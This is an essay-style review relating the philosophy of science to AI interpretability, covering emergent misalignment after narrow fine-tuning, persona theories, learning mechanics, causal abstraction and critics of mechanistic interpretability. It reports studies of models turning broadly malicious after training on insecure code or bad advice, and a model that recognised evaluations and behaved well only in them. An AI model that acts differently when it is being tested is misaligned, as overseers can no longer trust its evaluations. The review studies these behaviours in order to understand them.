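Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far the original model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and training set. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the strongest correlation, so predictions for single prompts would probably be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,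 2026).

Format mattered too. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment was about half as common on average.

Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted to be evil. On average, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 in the fine-tuned models and only −0.08 in the prompted ones. They conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona. Olmo, however, was a large exception to the average pattern, with nearly the same correlation under the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

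Distance helps predict where misalignment will appear, but it doesn't explain why the model learns malice. The secure-code control used closely matched tasks, which should be about as far from the test questions, yet it did not produce misalignment. One still needs to know what the model learned from the faulty code. The answer could be a persona, if it becomes active mainly in situations that resemble the training data. This would be a weaker claim than saying that the model's whole character changed, and it would fit Li and colleagues' results better.

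The measurements can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Earlier researchers had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the weights' path, but Rao and colleagues found that the two did not reliably occur together. Wang and colleagues had reported that 120 examples of secure code almost completely restored a misaligned GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues did not test that model, but their result is a reason to check answer length in such experiments.

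### Darden and Maull's checklist

None of these researchers presents work on emergent misalignment as an interfield theory, so the following application of Darden and Maull's checklist is new. The persona selection model is the best candidate for such a theory because it connects behavior, internals and training data.

| Item on the checklist | In this case | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fields | Behavioral testing, interpretability and the study of training data | Partly |
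| Background knowledge connecting them | Training sets the weights, and the weights determine behavior | Yes |
| A shared phenomenon | Broad misbehavior after narrow training | Yes |
| A question that one field cannot answer | Behavioral tests show when this happens, but not why | Yes |
| A type of relation | Causal: training strengthens a persona, which changes behavior. Physical nature: a persona consists of patterns in activations | Plausible, but in dispute |
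| Attention to neglected items | Villains and sarcasm in pre-training text | Yes |
| New predictions | See below | Partly |
| New lines of research | Searches for the text behind persona features | Yes |

One reason to doubt that the studies of behavior, internals and training data are separate fields is that one team often does all the work. Wang and colleagues designed the behavioral tests and studied the internals in the same project, whereas breeders and cytologists had different training and techniques. Barez and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability with behavioral evaluation, but they count the study of learning dynamics and the tracing of training data as methods of interpretability, which makes two fields rather than three.

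In genetics, predictions ran in both directions between genes and chromosomes. Here the record is mixed:

- From internals to behavior: a rise in the toxic persona feature came before any misalignment that the tests could detect, as more bad data went into the mixture.
- From behavior to internals: if different training sets cause the same misbehavior, the models should have a common internal cause. This worked for several kinds of advice and failed for insecure code.
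- From data to behavior: insecure code should be harmless if the user requests it. This is correct, but Betley and colleagues had observed it before Marks and colleagues published their theory, so it was a result to explain and not a new prediction.
- From internals to data: text that activates persona features should cause misalignment. Human-written text did not, while newly generated text with similar content did.

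The main weakness of this case, compared with the chromosome theory, is that its evidence is less independent. Biologists used separate methods to identify the fruit fly's linkage groups and its chromosome pairs, and the two matched. Wang and colleagues selected their ten features because they changed misalignment, so the match between features and behavior partly results from the selection. Random features are a useful control, but they do not make the selection independent of behavior.

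Research on emergent misalignment also has nothing as precise as Bridges's prediction of a fly's chromosomes from its eye color. The closest result is from Wang and colleagues, who found that models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and that a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in the first group. Steering with that feature also produced absurd answers. This link between a particular feature and a particular kind of behavior is promising. In a stronger test, researchers would use new training sets and predict, before examining the models, which features would become more active and how each model would misbehave.

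Cytologists could agree on what a chromosome was, whereas researchers who study emergent misalignment identify personas using learned features, average directions and changes in weights. It is not clear that these all refer to the same thing. For now, the persona selection model has at best reached the stage of Sutton's parallels, with some good interventions but no settled account of what a persona is inside a network.

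### Learning mechanics as a second candidate

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a different partner for interpretability, which they call learning mechanics. This would be a mathematical theory of how training shapes a network's internal representations, final weights and performance. In its simplest form, training follows the rule

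θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for the weights after t steps, L for the error on the training data, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of a step. Simon and colleagues liken this to an equation of motion in physics. The rule itself is completely known, but its consequences are very hard to work out for a large network with real data.

Their case that such a theory is possible rests on five kinds of existing work:

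- simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly
- limiting cases, such as infinitely wide networks
- simple empirical laws, such as those relating a network's performance to its size
- methods for separating out the effects of settings such as step size
- patterns that recur across different networks and tasks

Learning mechanics would mostly describe averages and other summary quantities rather than explain every detail. Simon and colleagues want it to start from first principles, make testable numerical predictions and have clearly stated limits. They expect it to relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology, with each supporting the other.

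By Darden and Maull's definitions, this is more a proposal for a field than an interfield theory. The relation "physics to biology" is not yet specific, because it leaves open what a feature or a circuit would be in the mathematics of training.

Learning mechanics is closer to Nagel's ideal in one respect. Simon and colleagues allow temporary assumptions about weights and performance but want researchers eventually to explain these from first principles. They list Boyle's law, which is part of Nagel's own example, as a physical counterpart to the empirical laws of deep learning. Deriving a law about a network's error from the training rule would be much like deriving the gas law from the motions of molecules. The bridge law would be easier to find, because the error is already defined in terms of the weights. But this derivation would leave generalizations about honesty or malice unreduced.

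Emergent misalignment is a problem on which the two approaches could be combined. In principle, a model could learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. Reddy and colleagues summarize a 2026 argument by Soligo and colleagues that this does not happen because general misalignment is a more stable solution than the narrow one and has a lower training error. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules on one narrow task to find a model with an equally low error and better general behavior, but found no strong example. This is consistent with the argument, although it does not prove that no such model exists.

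A theory of training might predict when a model will learn the general solution, and interpretability researchers could identify that solution in the model's activations. A theory that did both would specify how the two fields are related, and researchers could test it by predicting, before training, which datasets will cause broad misalignment.

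## Is interpretability reduction or mechanism discovery?

Philosophers who write about interpretability mostly describe it as a search for mechanisms, as in molecular biology or neuroscience. Some critics think it is misguided because it is reductionist. The disagreement comes partly from the word "reductionist", which can mean deducing one theory from another, explaining a whole by its parts, or treating the smallest parts as the most important.

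### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study complex networks the way biologists study organisms. Engineers choose a network's layout, but training determines what each part does. So researchers have to break a behavior down into simpler tasks, look for the parts that perform them, and test the result by experiment.

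Their main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues wanted to know how it detects curves. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron and used these images to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families. Then they followed the connections backward from the curve neurons to the input. Neurons that respond to simple edges feed neurons that respond to lines, and lines and short curves combine into longer curves. To check whether the curve neurons responded only to certain curved objects, the researchers tried artificial shapes. The neurons responded to curves of any color or filling. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of the trained one. The new circuit responded to the same images much as the trained one did.

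Following connections backward resembles Darden's backward chaining. The handmade circuit was enough to detect curves, whereas strengthening one set of synapses did not frighten untrained rats. Neuroscientists seldom have such evidence that a mechanism is sufficient. But detecting curves is only an early step in classifying an image, and the example does not show that the later steps are as easy to describe.

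Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition of a mechanism directly to explainable AI (XAI). For an image classifier, the set-up conditions are the trained weights and an image, the activities are the operations in each layer, and the termination condition is a list of probabilities, one for each type of object. Rabiza also considers whether a network is a mechanism, since it is a mathematical description that many kinds of hardware can run, and strict mechanists want the physical parts described too. Rabiza replies that an account of a network is a "mechanism sketch" that deliberately leaves out some structural detail. By Machamer and colleagues' definitions, such an account is closer to a schema, because engineers can supply the missing facts about the hardware, whereas the Dallas graph is a sketch because it leaves out parts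 of the computation itself.

### Is there one correct way to divide a network?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that interpretability researchers look for mechanisms, but they reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and a whole mechanism of channels and ions in another. Which level matters most depends on the researcher's goal. Williams and colleagues therefore think that feature splitting, in which larger transcoders or autoencoders divide one feature into several, may not be a failure to find the right features. They also think the charge of reductionism is mistaken, because a mechanist need not treat lower levels as more real or more important than higher ones.

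This answers only one version of the charge, because someone can give all levels equal importance and still explain each whole by its parts. Kästner and Crook allow for this when they write that their interest in how a whole system works need not conflict with reductionist methods.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field more strictly, by four requirements for explanations. An explanation must concern the model itself, refer to things that are really in it, describe causes step by step, and be open to refutation. It is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the network's own at each layer, so an explanation that reaches the right answers through different intermediate steps would not be faithful. A complete list of the weights would be perfectly faithful, which is why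 they also want explanations to be compressed into something a person can understand.

They hold that a network has a single ideal explanation of its behavior on a given range of inputs, which is hard to reconcile with Williams and colleagues' pluralism. Both views could be right if the ideal explanation is a complete account of the computation and researchers derive different simplified descriptions from it. The views conflict if two descriptions with the same purpose and level of detail contradict each other, which is a real possibility.

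### Two kinds of critic

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object that researchers are working at too low a level. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. They expect that AI models, whose behavior depends on a vast number of weak connections, will also be better understood at a higher level. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could condense its behavior into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. They suggest that if this were possible, the model would not have needed to be so large. A short summary would also leave out the rare cases in which AI systems are most likely to be dangerous.

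The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because an explanation of one behavior does not have to summarize the whole model. The curve circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but Olah's team could describe it in a few sentences because the same patterns recur many times. The argument about rare cases is stronger, because simplifying the mechanism in the proofs about small networks' accuracy made the guarantees much weaker.

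Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from higher-level patterns, as representation engineering does. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that accompany a property such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability too, so the two sides disagree more about what to call the research than about what researchers should do. The comparison with the weather also has a weak point, since meteorologists have well-tested equations for moving air that let them ignore single molecules, but nobody has such equations for a model's honesty.

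Another group of critics doubts that explanation is the right goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that it has turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now judges its work by results on "proxy tasks", measurable problems on today's models that stand in for problems expected with future ones. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had earlier worked out how the small network adds, explained the change in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

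The DeepMind team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They got the best direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and they understood little of how the model recognized tests. The DeepMind team also warns that side effects of such interventions are hard to rule out.

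The example shows that an intervention can be useful even when its mechanism is not fully known, as with many drugs. Knowing the mechanism may still be necessary for some purposes. The team suggests tasks that test understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability should do "model biology" on worrying behavior, so even this approach still relies partly on the comparison with biology.

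### Computing an output is not deriving a theory

A reductionist might reply that nobody needs to look for a reduction, because a network's weights already determine everything it does. The weights do determine the output for every input, but that does not amount to a reduction in Nagel's sense:

1. From the weights and one input, a computer can calculate the output exactly.
2. Each calculation gives one fact, whereas a theory of behavior makes general claims. A general claim requires either a calculation for every input it covers or an argument that covers many inputs at once.
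3. Trying every input is out of the question for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens.
4. An argument that covers many inputs must have a conclusion. Someone has to state the theory of behavior and connect its terms to the network's numbers. Physicists knew the gas laws before they derived them from molecules.
5. Researchers have few precise theories of this kind for language models. "Training on bad advice makes a model malicious", for example, holds for only some of its answers and depends on the format of the training data.

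Step 3 doesn't apply to very small networks, such as the one that adds, and researchers have found shorter proofs for slightly larger ones. So there is no barrier in principle between computing and deriving. But for large models, researchers have no manageable argument and usually no theory to derive.

Scaling laws are the best counterexample to step 5. They relate a network's average error to its size and to the amount of training data and computation. In its simplest form, such a law says

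E = cN⁻ᵃ

where E is the error, N is the number of weights, and c and a are constants fitted to measurements. If a were 0.1, a network ten times as large would have about 79 percent of the error. This is as definite as the gas law. But a scaling law compares networks of different sizes, so it cannot follow from the weights of any one of them. The premises would have to describe training and data, as in the proposed learning mechanics. Deriving the law would be a true reduction, but it would not explain how a particular model answers a question about Dallas.

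A reductionist can also point to the quality of the evidence. Kästner and Crook note that researchers know a network's weights and design completely, can make any intervention precisely, and can build networks that are easier to study. Biologists have none of these advantages to the same degree, so a defender of reduction could reasonably blame gaps in the allosteric theory on missing chemical facts.

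Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the opposite conclusion from this. They call networks an example of the pitfalls of reductionism, because researchers know every part and still do not understand the system. They compare these researchers to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. The case of networks shows that complete knowledge of the lower level is not enough to produce a reduction, but not that a reduction is impossible. A reduction also requires higher-level concepts and their links to the weights, and researchers who look for features and circuits are trying to supply both.

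### Causal abstraction

A formal framework called causal abstraction combines elements of both accounts. Like Nagel's model, it needs an explicit translation between two levels, and like the mechanists' account, it tests claims by intervention. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, base their version on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern and by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. The lower level is a network, and the upper level is a simple algorithm that the network may be carrying out. The translation, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The main condition is

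τ(i(s)) = j(τ(s))

Here s is a state of the network, i is an intervention on it, and j is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

For example, an algorithm might add three numbers by computing S = a + b and then outputting S + c. A network has a neuron h whose activation is 10(a + b), and it outputs h/10 + c. The translation is S = h/10. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 4, then h is 30, S is 3, and both output 7. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 0, then h is 50. When we copy that value of h into the first run, the network outputs 5 + 4 = 9. The translation of h = 50 is S = 5, and changing S from 3 to 5 in the algorithm also gives 9, so the condition holds for this intervention.

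A second network also contains h but calculates its output without using it.

| | Algorithm | Network that uses h | Network that ignores h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| After setting S to 5, or h to 50 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

A researcher can read a + b from h in both networks, but the intervention shows that only one uses it. In practice, researchers try many such swaps and report how often the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Replacing Texas with California in Haiku was an informal test of the same kind.

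If someone proved that the condition held for every intervention, the algorithm's behavior would follow from the network's, with τ as the bridge law. This would meet Nagel's requirements for reduction and also give mechanists the intermediate steps they look for. A finite number of successful swaps supports the claim that the condition always holds, but doesn't prove it. Williams and colleagues see the framework as pluralist, because one network can have both coarse and detailed algorithms as abstractions.

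### Many explanations that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could search it exhaustively for circuits. You can build XOR from simpler operations in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

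They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. Starting from the algorithms, they tested two candidates and found that both could be located in the network, in 159 ways altogether, all of which passed every swap.

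The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

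Some of these numbers are less alarming than they look. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an interpretation of a neuron has to fit very few cases. Many of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two. Several circuits may also contribute at once in the full network, so one that works alone is not necessarily the one the network relies on. Similarly, either side of a mouse's brain can maintain a planned movement.

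The two successful algorithms are harder to explain away. Pluralism does not help much, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and type of explanation fixed, so the competing accounts did not differ in their level of detail or in whether they served prediction or control. The result supports Franklin-Hall's complaint that mechanists have no rule for choosing the right parts. It also counts against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's idea of a single ideal explanation, unless stricter tests can rule out the rivals. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since an entirely different explanation might need only one more neuron.

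They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a network's answers could likewise accept several explanations. But a researcher who wants to disable a dangerous behavior needs to know whether a second circuit would still produce it after the first is disabled.

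### When any explanation fits

Sutter and colleagues found a more basic problem. Researchers usually do not know the translation in advance, so they train one to make as many swaps as possible succeed. Most use linear translations, which amount to rotating the space of activations and then reading off some of the coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any limit on the translation, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

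- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from actual runs, which are the swaps researchers normally make. It holds because activations that differ for every input contain all the information about the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore recover the input, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose activations that make the network give the required output.

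A translation can itself compute the variable that researchers then attribute to the network. Suppose a layer only stores a, b and c, and the network adds all three in the next step. Researchers who translate the layer into the coordinates a + b, a − b and c will find S = a + b there, although the network has not yet added a and b. If a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, replacing S = 3 with 5 and translating back changes a to 2 and b to 3, so the output is 9, as the algorithm predicts. This translation is linear, so restricting researchers to linear translations does not entirely remove the problem.

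Sutter and colleagues then trained translations on real networks. In one task, a language model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and answers with the other. With a flexible nonlinear translation, swaps succeeded essentially every time in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear translations, swaps came close to perfect success only in a fully trained model.

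An explanation is empty if its translation already contains the answer, whether one calls it a reduction or a mechanism. Oppenheim and Putnam's explanation of transparency by "Tran" atoms is empty in this way. Allowing only linear translations is meant to guard against this, much like their rule of fixing each level's vocabulary in advance. But the restriction relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do not always do so. Researchers may therefore miss real mechanisms if they keep the restriction, or "find" ones that do not exist if they drop it.

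Testing translations on new material helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on some names and tested it on others, it mostly failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited examples and apply it elsewhere. One of their algorithms also never scored much above 50 percent, even with a flexible translation, probably because the translation was not powerful enough. So some explanations do fail in practice, but success in a trained model means little unless the same procedure fails in a model with random weights.

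### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, respond to these results by asking researchers to claim only what their experiments can establish. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: do certain activations differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers?
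- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- Counterfactual: on a particular prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse?

Showing that a model's activations correlate with refusal does not show that they cause it. Even if changing them causes refusals, the model may normally refuse through a different mechanism. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. They describe the study as a pilot, and its result depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

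The third kind of question is easier to answer for networks than for animals, because a researcher can rerun exactly the same prompt with one activation changed but can't return a rat to exactly the same state. It is still hard to show that the changed activation represents refusal and nothing else.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that evidence often identifies a group of explanations that no available test can separate, and that researchers can then claim only what those explanations have in common. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In the XOR network, researchers can justifiably say that each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR alone, but not that any one of them is the circuit that computes XOR. The same caution applies to features that change between training runs.

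How much a researcher needs to identify depends on the purpose. They can sort prompts into two classes even if the recovered features are mixtures of the real ones, but to edit a single piece of knowledge, they have to separate it from the rest. This view keeps Williams and colleagues' point that purposes matter, and adds that an explanation fails if it doesn't identify enough for its purpose.

It also lets Joshi and colleagues answer the pragmatists that success on a proxy task is informative about future models only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail later. The DeepMind team had expected simple classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to outperform others on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team saw this as a reason to spend less effort on sparse autoencoders. Joshi and colleagues instead attribute such failures to training data that did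 not determine which features would carry over, and say that their approach makes the failures predictable. Their case would be stronger if they predicted such a failure before anyone ran the test.
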